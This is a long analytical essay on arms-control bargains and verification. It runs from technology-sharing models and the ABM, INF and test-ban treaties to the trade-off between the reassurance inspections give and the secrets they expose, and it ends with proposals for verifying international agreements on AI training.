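The parties can make compliance worth more instead of catching more breaches. If access to Alder's technology raises Birch's C from 6 to 8, and Birch would lose that access after a breach, the q required when T is 22 falls from 0.8 to 0.7. This works only if Alder can cut off the access. If Birch would keep the benefit even after a breach, T and R would also rise by 2, and the required q would stay at 0.8.

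Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain of this kind in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. Two states do research in each period, and each discovery has some chance of producing a transformative AI that ends the race. New technology sometimes fails in ways that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the trailing state resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

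Sharing technology can work where payments fail. If the leader only sent money, the gap would widen until the other state was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The other state would foresee this and start racing before it was too late, so the leader might never offer the deal. Sharing technology keeps the other state close enough that its threat to resume racing still matters.

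For some payoffs, the states can agree only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the follower must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share. Lower stakes can also make agreement harder. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the follower would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer one.

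The bargain can survive without complete monitoring. In one version, the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, but would notice if that research caused a failure. For some payoffs the follower still complies, because research is costly, failures hurt it too, and it is a long way from winning. For others it would cheat, so the leader refuses to share its discoveries. In another version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, and the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the follower can't tell this from cheating, and the agreement collapses.

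The model doesn't include the international agency in the paper's title, but Stafford and Trager suggest in their conclusion that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could arrange such bargains. It would share knowledge with states that give up specified research and help organise sanctions against those that break their word. Their precedent is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Many of these states objected to the original American and Soviet draft, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty only after negotiators added promises of access to civilian nuclear technology. However, Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. In the compliance condition, the help may have raised T as well as C.

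The states in Stafford and Trager's model know each other's payoffs, which is partly why they can manage with so little monitoring. A leader has less need to watch for cheating if it can work out that its rival wouldn't gain from it. If it didn't know the rival's payoffs, it would have to rely on inspections or share only technology that would be of little use in a breakout.

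## How did the ABM Treaty hold between rivals who wanted different things?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend its whole territory against nuclear missiles. The treaty lasted almost thirty years, but historians still disagree about why either government signed it, so it is some evidence of how far rivals can cooperate without knowing each other's motives.

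According to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, ABM systems of the time used large radars to work out roughly where incoming missiles were, then fired nuclear-tipped interceptors at them. Robert McNamara, President Lyndon Johnson's defence secretary, argued that such systems would feed the arms race. If one side could stop 100 missiles, the other could restore its threat by building 100 more, and both would have spent a great deal without gaining an advantage.

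Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A country that struck first might destroy most of its enemy's missiles and count on its defences to stop the rest. According to the theory of *strategic stability*, both sides are therefore safer when neither can escape retaliation.

### Glassboro

Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States made the case to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defences as well as offensive weapons.

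Kosygin had already heard the argument from the British. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) describes his talks in London that February. He said he fully understood that one side's defences encouraged the other to build more offensive weapons. He also said ABM systems were very costly, so he did not want to develop them. But he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. He also thought any money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons.

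*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, probably written in 1968, summarises the talks at Glassboro. On the morning of 23 June, Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more tension than missile defences. Over lunch, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, and Kosygin replied that he would agree if the talks covered both kinds. Johnson and McNamara assured him they would. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still said the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems. He also wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

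The setting may have made the misunderstanding worse. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin in private. Thompson reported this in an August 1967 letter published by the National Security Archive. Dobrynin thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, and Thompson added that the lunch broke up before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin also implied that Soviet officials had debated the question at length, and that diplomats found it hard to answer the military's technical arguments.

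The Soviet government had suggested a combined deal a year earlier. Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, a Soviet diplomat's memoir, recalls that in March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to explore limiting defensive and offensive weapons together. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, was unenthusiastic. When Johnson later offered such a deal in person, Kosygin did not seem to believe him.

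### Why did Moscow change its position?

In the summer of 1968 the two governments agreed to negotiate on both kinds of weapon. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern there that ABM systems were destabilising. In April 1970 the Americans proposed, as one option, that each side defend only its capital, and the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest.

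One explanation is that Soviet leaders had come to accept the theory of strategic stability. Timerbaev shows that some Soviet officials held similar views before Glassboro. His superior at the foreign ministry, Kirill Novikov, thought that an effective national defence was virtually impossible to build, and that trying would provoke the other side into adding offensive weapons. But as Timerbaev remembers it, the leadership simply believed that defence was good and offence was evil. When the ministry proposed a review, a leading scientist behind the Soviet ABM system asked Timerbaev how anyone could forbid defence.

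Timerbaev's memoir is good evidence that the argument had Soviet supporters, but weaker evidence that they won. He wrote it roughly four decades later, from the perspective of the ministry that looks best in the story. He does not describe the Politburo changing its mind.

Soviet leaders also had reasons to sign that did not depend on the theory. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a Central Intelligence Agency report from August 1970 which says that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it realised that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system. Soviet leaders would give up little by limiting their defences if those defences did not work well.

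The Soviet Union may also have feared losing a race in electronics. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, says ABM systems concerned the Soviets most and that their negotiators pressed for limits on the technologically advanced American ones. He also cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow wanted to turn its growing military power into diplomatic influence and prestige. A treaty with equal limits would publicly confirm that the Soviet Union had caught up.

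Soviet behaviour in the talks fits all these explanations. For example, Soviet negotiators proposed an explicit ban on national missile defence. They might have done so because they thought such defences were dangerous for everyone, or because they expected the American system to be better than their own.

The Soviet preference for keeping a defence around Moscow is slightly more revealing. In August 1970 the Americans also offered a complete ban, but the Soviet delegation still preferred to allow defences around the capitals. A government that objected to all missile defences might have accepted the ban. But a small system around Moscow could offer some protection against China, Britain or France without threatening America's ability to retaliate, so even a government committed to stability might have wanted to keep it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, calls the evidence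 on Soviet motives limited and mixed.

### What did Nixon and Kissinger want?

The American records are much fuller, and they don't show a government united behind strategic stability either. Johnson had wanted to avoid an expensive and unpopular ABM race, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. Richard Nixon, who succeeded him in January 1969, had promised voters that he would restore American superiority. That March his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a twelve-site ABM system called Safeguard. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American computers and electronics would eventually make it far better than anything the Soviet Union could build.

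In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that banning ABM systems was "probably not in our interest". Without American defences, more Soviet missiles would get through in retaliation for an American first strike, and Kissinger thought this might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Believers in strategic stability wanted a ban for much the same reason, since a president who expected devastating retaliation would be less likely to strike first.

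Congress then made Laird's plan much harder to carry out. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. According to Maurer, Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their twelve sites soon. They began to support a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the small number of sites Congress would pay for.

Some illustrative payoffs show why Laird and Packard could switch to supporting a treaty without changing their view of missile defence. Suppose Laird valued a treaty at 5, a race with full funding at 7, and a race in which Congress refused to pay at 2. If he thought funding was 80% likely, a race was worth 6 on average, so he was in deadlock and preferred to race. If the chance fell to 40%, a race was worth only 4, so the treaty was better. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed more willing to pay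 for sites that would protect missile silos, so Laird and Packard regretted the strict limits they had supported.

Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected the Soviet Union to reject the capital-only proposal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. When the Soviet delegation showed interest instead, Laird worried that the news would leak and damage Safeguard in Congress. Kissinger said privately in August 1971 that he couldn't understand how his own side had come to accept the idea.

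By then the Americans had asked for four sites for themselves and one for the Soviet Union. Nixon knew his negotiators thought Moscow would never accept this, but he hoped the demand would make Soviet leaders fear a much larger American system. The Soviet delegates found the demand absurd. Over the following months the Americans reduced it to three sites and then two, though Kissinger privately admitted he had no military rationale for the missile sites. The two governments settled on two sites each.

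The two sides reached an agreement even though Nixon was trying to mislead the Soviets about American plans. His public statements after the signing revealed little more. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons, and Nixon also described the agreements as a way to reduce fear on both sides. Yet Cameron says Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts. He accepted the deal because Congress opposed new weapons programmes and he thought he could not avoid the "peace issue" with an election coming. He also pressed ahead with missiles carrying several warheads each, which the companion Interim Agreement did not restrict. That choice suggests strategic stability was not his government's main aim.

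The treaty's preamble states the American theory that limiting ABM systems would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". After the signing, it was common knowledge that both governments were willing to sign that statement, but not that either believed it.

### One treaty, several purposes

Maurer argues that the treaty succeeded because people with different aims could all support it. The main division in Washington was between officials who wanted stability and those who wanted a military advantage over the Soviet Union. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament later supported the treaty too.

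| Supporters | What they wanted | What the treaty offered them |
|---|---|---|
| State Department and arms control agency | Stability | Strict and permanent limits that took effect at once |
| Laird, Packard and their allies | Advantage | Limits on Soviet defences while American research continued, and a right to withdraw |
| Disarmament campaigners, by the 1980s | Fewer nuclear weapons | Conditions in which both sides could cut offensive forces |

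The first two groups could compromise because they cared about different periods. Officials who thought missile defences were inherently destabilising got immediate limits on them. Laird's side expected the technology and the mood in Congress to improve, so it was satisfied with keeping the option to build defences later.

Maurer's evidence comes mainly from American factions, but something similar may have been true between the two governments. If Moscow expected to lose a race in the 1970s, and Laird expected to win one in the 1990s, both could expect to gain from a delay. Complete frankness might even have made agreement harder, since Soviet leaders would have had less reason to sign a treaty they thought would only buy the Americans time.

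### The terms

Article I of the ABM Treaty (reproduced with a summary by the Federation of American Scientists) forbade each side to build a defence of its national territory or "a base for such a defense". But Article III allowed each side one defence site around its capital and another around a field of intercontinental missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not combine to protect a whole region.

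Neither side got much from its second site. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicted that critics would complain of a worthless defence for American missiles and a useless one for Washington "that no one wants". In 1974 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site, and the United States kept the one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon shut down.

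Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Article VI is meant to prevent either side from building a national defence out of other equipment. Neither side may give ordinary anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles, and any new early-warning radar must stand at the edge of the country and face outward.

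Each side was to check the other's compliance by *national technical means*, its own remote monitoring equipment, such as satellites. Article XII forbade deliberate concealment and interference with the other side's equipment. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two governments could raise suspicions and volunteer information. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the commission could not punish anyone. Under Article XV, either side could withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, but it had to say what those events were.

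### What a satellite could check

A nationwide defence needed large radars to direct the interceptors. The radars took years to build and could not move, so satellites had many chances to photograph one before it was working. Launch sites were also hard to hide in the numbers needed to protect a whole country. A few hidden launchers would have been harder to find, but of little use. For the compliance condition, this meant that the chance of detection was high and the response window was long.

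The negotiators based other rules on things each side could observe. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) restrict phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Except in certain permitted uses, a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres may not exceed three million. A radar with a 300-square-metre antenna would reach the limit at 10,000 watts. Analysts could measure the antenna in a photograph, but they had to estimate the power in other ways.

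No photograph could show whether an anti-aircraft missile was good enough to hit a nuclear warhead, so the treaty also banned testing such missiles "in an ABM mode". The Americans explained that this would include firing one at a target that flew like a strategic missile, or firing one higher than aircraft fly. A government would be reluctant to rely on a weapon it had never tested, and the other side could watch the tests.

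Research was harder to check because scientists could work on a new sensor or laser indoors, where satellites couldn't see it. That was one reason the treaty left research free. Laird's side also wanted research to continue, and State Department officials wanted to avoid being surprised by a new technology.

Supporters of a complete ban on ABM systems argued that it would be easier to verify, because any test would prove a violation. The treaty allowed some testing, so each side had to work out whether a particular test was legal. Maurer says Laird's side accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep developing its own technology.

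The Soviets stayed secretive even about facts the Americans already knew. The Americans named their own test ranges and said the Soviet one was near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation would not formally confirm this, but said both sides understood what the test ranges were and that national means were enough to identify them. This reply made the location common knowledge for the purposes of the treaty.

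In 1977 the two governments reviewed the treaty and agreed that it had worked well in its first five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, whenever the United States raised a concern in the commission, either the Soviet activity stopped, though in one case only after a long time, or further information eased the concern.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States detected a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was far from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory, so the treaty did not allow it as an early-warning radar. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the agreed statements allowed.

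Satellites had done the monitoring well, but verification also required a judgement about the radar's purpose. Photographs showed its location and the direction it faced, and both counted against the Soviet explanation. Neither the photographs nor the commission could force the Soviet government to accept that conclusion. The United States continued to press the matter. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains instructions for the treaty's third five-year review, lists getting the Soviet Union to dismantle this radar and another at Gomel as a leading aim. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty and agreed to take it down.

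The six-year argument did little military harm because one unfinished radar could not defend the country. The Soviet Union would also have needed many more interceptors and other radars, and building them would have given the United States further warning. The same delay would have been disastrous in a contest where a breach could succeed within months.

The radar revealed less about Soviet motives. A government preparing a national defence would have wanted one, but so would a government with a gap in its early-warning network that did not want to pay to build somewhere more remote. The United States could demand that the radar be dismantled without knowing which explanation was true.

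### A new reading of the old text

In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a new interpretation of the treaty that would let it test more of the technology in its Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that included weapons in space. Article V forbids testing space-based ABM systems, so the argument depended on what counts as an ABM system. Article II defines one as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.

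On the traditional reading, the word "currently" means these parts are only examples, so the ban also covers a laser in orbit. Supporters of the new reading said the ban covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. They relied on an agreed statement that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, the parties would discuss how to limit them. They argued that this would be unnecessary if the treaty had already banned such systems. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the statement was about fixed systems on land, which Article V does not mention.

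Burr's documents support the traditional reading, at least of what the American government intended. In August 1971 Nixon told his negotiators to seek a ban on developing or testing any ABM system based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile land vehicles. He also wanted both sides to understand that neither could use future technology to get around the agreement. But he forbade detailed discussion of future systems, to avoid drawing attention to American interest in them. This may have contributed to what Maurer calls an ambiguous negotiating record.

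This dispute was over what the treaty allowed, so Soviet satellites could not have settled it. The Reagan administration was open about the tests it wanted and claimed that they were legal. The new technology was not ready for serious testing while Reagan was in office, and the Clinton administration later returned to the traditional reading of the treaty.

### The end of the treaty

By the late 1990s many American supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready. They also worried about small missile forces in countries such as North Korea, which the treaty had not been written to address. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could deploy a limited defence, but Russia refused. The next president, George W. Bush, was more determined to build one, but in 2001 his administration postponed some tests that might have broken the treaty,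 which was still in force.

Bush formally notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty ended six months later. He used a withdrawal clause that Laird's side had insisted on three decades earlier, though the Soviet delegates thought it unnecessary.

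The United States had earlier passed up a chance to leave the treaty. In May 1972 its negotiators announced that it might withdraw if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The two sides missed that deadline, but the United States stayed. It then had no missile defence ready that it wanted to build and Congress would fund, so leaving would have gained it little.

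By 2001 the American government preferred leaving both countries free to build missile defences to keeping both restrained. Game theorists call this deadlock, and better satellites could not have saved the agreement. Maurer points out that withdrawal was a natural conclusion for people who had always seen the treaty as a way to gain time, while those who valued it for stability saw a betrayal. Russia still wanted the treaty, but it did not have to respond within the six months' notice. The United States would need years to build a defence that could threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, and Russia could watch it being built.

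## Why have rivals refused inspections that would reassure them?

The ABM Treaty didn't need inspectors because a national missile defence required large radars that satellites could photograph. Many other weapons are easier to hide, or look like civilian equipment. To prove that it isn't building them, a state has to let its rival inspect its facilities, and states have usually refused. The rival may take a refusal as a sign of cheating, since a state with nothing to hide seems to have no reason to refuse.

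### Enough to reassure, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why even an honest state might refuse inspections. They start from the premise that arms races are wasteful. Two states could usually negotiate the same settlement without paying for the weapons, so some agreement would leave both better off.

Access that would reassure a rival may also help it win a war or an arms race, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn about the permitted ones, including how to attack them. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can open its bases and factories until its rival is satisfied.

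In their model, one state may arm while the other watches it. In each round, the watcher either offers a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as attacking or arming itself. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail. Monitors make the watcher more likely to notice an attempt, but they also help it do better in any conflict.

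When the watcher can see enough from outside, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, the access must be great enough to deter cheating, but not so great that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Some invented figures for Alder and Birch show how these two requirements can clash:

| Access that Birch allows | Chance that Alder answers a breach in time | Alder's payoff from exploiting what it learns |
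|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2 |
| The gates of its data centres | 60% | 4 |
| Inside its data centres | 80% | 7 |
| Everywhere | 95% | 9 |

Suppose Alder gets a payoff of 6 from keeping the agreement. If a 50% chance of a timely response is enough to deter Birch, inspectors can stay at the gates, and Alder has no reason to abuse what they learn. If deterring Birch takes an 80% chance, the inspectors have to go inside, and Alder would then rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. In that case, no level of access is both sufficient to deter Birch and safe for Birch to allow.

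Inspections were meant to work without Alder knowing Birch's motives, but they require Birch to judge Alder's. Birch can safely open its data centres only if it believes Alder would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it sees there. This problem doesn't arise in Coe and Vaynman's model, where both states know all the payoffs.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing useful to the other side, the two states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, each state would start responding to a breach as early as it would have without a deal. That is less reassuring for AI developers who have paused, because they would need time to restart.

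### An empty cupboard and a president's palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. The treaties needed no inspections because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new one.

The same powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. A country could expand its army quickly by calling up conscripts, and its civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was cheating. Inspections could have helped, and British and French officials thought the inspections in defeated Germany had worked.

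Britain refused inspections at home because it was weaker than it looked. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

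Inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War threatened the survival of its ruler, Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. During those years the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

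Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. They misjudged Iraq's motives, so incomplete information about its payoffs did as much harm as incomplete information about its weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had posed no danger to Saddam. That claim is less certain, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

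### A sensor at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily miss them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. This would have let the Soviets demand access to any site in the United States. Their inspectors might have learned about American stealth technology, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections.

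One Soviet factory posed a difficulty because it produced both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Coe and Vaynman describe how American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory exit. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes, so inspectors could use the sensor to tell them apart without opening the canisters. The Soviets still watched the sensor closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

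Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what inspections would reveal. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him. Several had concluded that the generals mostly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the agreement was possible because both sides believed inspections had become safe enough. But the Soviets reassessed the risk of inspections while Gorbachev was changing policy towards the West more generally. Leaders who already wanted a treaty may have found it easier to decide that inspections were harmless.

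### Is secrecy the real obstacle?

Some sceptics of arms control, such as the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), object to the assumption that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can overcome such reluctance by offering concessions, since avoiding an arms race saves enough to leave both sides better off. If no available concession is worth as much to a state as its weapons, the game is a deadlock, and safer inspections won't help.

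States also sign many agreements that have no formal checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight mechanism. Some of these treaties limit things that rivals can see for themselves, as the naval treaties did, which fits the theory. States also signed others that may offer little assurance.

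In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that arms control can become possible when political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, creates uncertainty. In this account, states that had relied on informal understandings turn to agreements with light monitoring as a hedge, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

### Missile silos and biotechnology

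The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) single out two properties in *Dual Use Deception*. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors might learn.

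| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in silos: few obstacles to checking | Warships: states use their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections needed, but tolerable | Biotechnology: intrusive inspections needed, but too revealing |

A missile silo has no civilian use and usually stands apart from other activities, so inspectors who visit one learn little about the rest of the armed forces or the economy. Biotechnology has civilian uses and is often mixed in with other activities. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors might have to study the whole process to find out which it is making, and could learn valuable trade secrets as they do.

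Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. They place five of the 24 technologies they studied in this zone in recent decades: biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and space technology. The only notable agreement they found on any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system and which the Soviet Union secretly broke. In the 1990s the United States passed up a chance to add routine inspections, mainly to protect its research on defences against biological weapons.

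A technology can move between categories. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. At that time, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different.

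Both changes probably helped. The second shows that a state that wants others to trust its civilian work can make that work easier to check by keeping it physically separate from its military projects.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because observers would need access to the inner workings of systems that armies and companies use for many purposes. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, though others could then respond only after the harm was done. They didn't test whether states could limit compute, because their data leaves out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Daley places large training clusters between silos and biotechnology. The buildings and their power supplies are easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

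### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of 1963 show that governments can agree to inspections in principle and still fail to agree on enough of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since the late 1950s. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of doubtful events. The Soviet Union argued that visits should be voluntary, because compulsory ones would expose secrets unrelated to testing.

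By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. According to an American government paper from that year, the Soviets mainly feared that inspectors travelling around the country might find targets, which would help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. Soviet leaders also objected, according to the paper, to having an authority on their territory that they did not control.

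Some invented figures show why seismology could not settle the number. Suppose seismometers record 20 doubtful events a year, and inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognise a test site. The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many of the events are really secret tests:

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 35% |
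| Five | 60% | 92% |

If five tests would bring only a modest advantage, a 50% chance of detection might deter them, and three inspections would be enough. Deterring tests that would bring a large advantage might take an 80% chance, which would require more than three inspections. Seismologists could estimate how many events would be doubtful, but they could not say how much risk a government should accept.

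The test ban treaty that negotiators signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where states could monitor one another without inspectors on the ground. It did not cover underground tests, so both sides kept their secrets and went on testing underground.

### How much doubt is tolerable?

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that judging verification "adequate" is a political decision as well as a technical one. Scientists can say how small an explosion their equipment can detect and how often it gives a false alarm, but politicians still have to decide whether the remaining chance of cheating matters.

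Opponents of the test ban could point to the remaining doubt about whether secret tests would be detected. A state might hide a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The effect was real, but it was less clear whether a state could find suitable rock, dig a big enough cavity and contain the explosion without being detected. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught.

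Later records suggest that detection, at least, was less of a problem than many had feared. Norway and the United States built a large array of seismometers called NORSAR to help verify a future ban. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, a comparison after the Cold War showed that NORSAR had registered every test in the American and Soviet records. This doesn't prove the sceptics of 1963 wrong, since they had older equipment and neither country had much reason to muffle underground tests, which were legal.

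Some scholars see domestic political disputes as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that these disputes matter only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections revealed nothing a rival could exploit, both governments could accept as many as their most suspicious critics wanted. That would satisfy critics who honestly feared cheating, but those who wanted to stop the treaty could keep asking for more.

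### How the problems could feed one another

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks AI would make these difficulties reinforce one another. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute. Each country would have warning of what the other was doing, but both could continue. Daley assumes both want this warning, but accepts that a country expecting a lasting lead might not.

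Suppose China fears that detailed records from its data centres would reveal too much, so it provides less data. The United States is then less sure that China is declaring every large run. American opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases China's fear. The same could happen with the roles reversed.

Better AI could speed up this cycle. A system that finds hidden training runs in monitoring data could also find other secrets there. Records of when chips are busy or broken might reveal little by themselves, but an analyst could combine them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The country under inspection must also consider what future AI could learn from data its rival has stored. More efficient training methods could also let developers build dangerous systems with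 runs too small to declare.

This is a forecast, and the historical evidence is mixed. Satellites revealed more than whether states were complying with arms treaties, but they also made some treaties possible because they could monitor a country without being let in. The cycle Daley describes is more likely when monitoring depends on data that a country can withhold.

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*, which means separating the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. The country under inspection should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory partly did this by measuring little besides the missile's second stage. A comparable tool for AI might show that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing how the run worked. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets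 in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a determined government. Filterability also can't stop a rival from combining the results with what its spies find elsewhere.

He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating, using test rules agreed beforehand, and independent teams to replicate the results. Opponents could still call a remaining risk unacceptable, but they would find it harder to present an untested trick as proof that the agreement could not work.

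Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He argues that if engineers can develop secure ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them, the remaining worries about secrecy would be no worse than those states have accepted before. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, which let states learn the drawbacks of inspections while less was at stake. His conclusion depends on technology that did not exist when he wrote.

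### Scientists before diplomats

One group of experts reduced doubts about a test ban long before governments were ready to sign one. In July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, created the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's proposal. According to *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, the group, mostly seismologists, was asked to specify what an international monitoring system should look like, and it began work before political negotiations started.

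The Group of Scientific Experts could build on a 1969 study which, according to Console's *The GSE Story*, suggested that 50 to 100 high-quality seismic stations could monitor underground explosions effectively. The Group spent twenty years developing and testing such ideas, and showed that a worldwide seismic system was feasible. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened only in 1994, according to the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. Governments adopted the treaty in 1996, with a monitoring system that drew on the Group's work.

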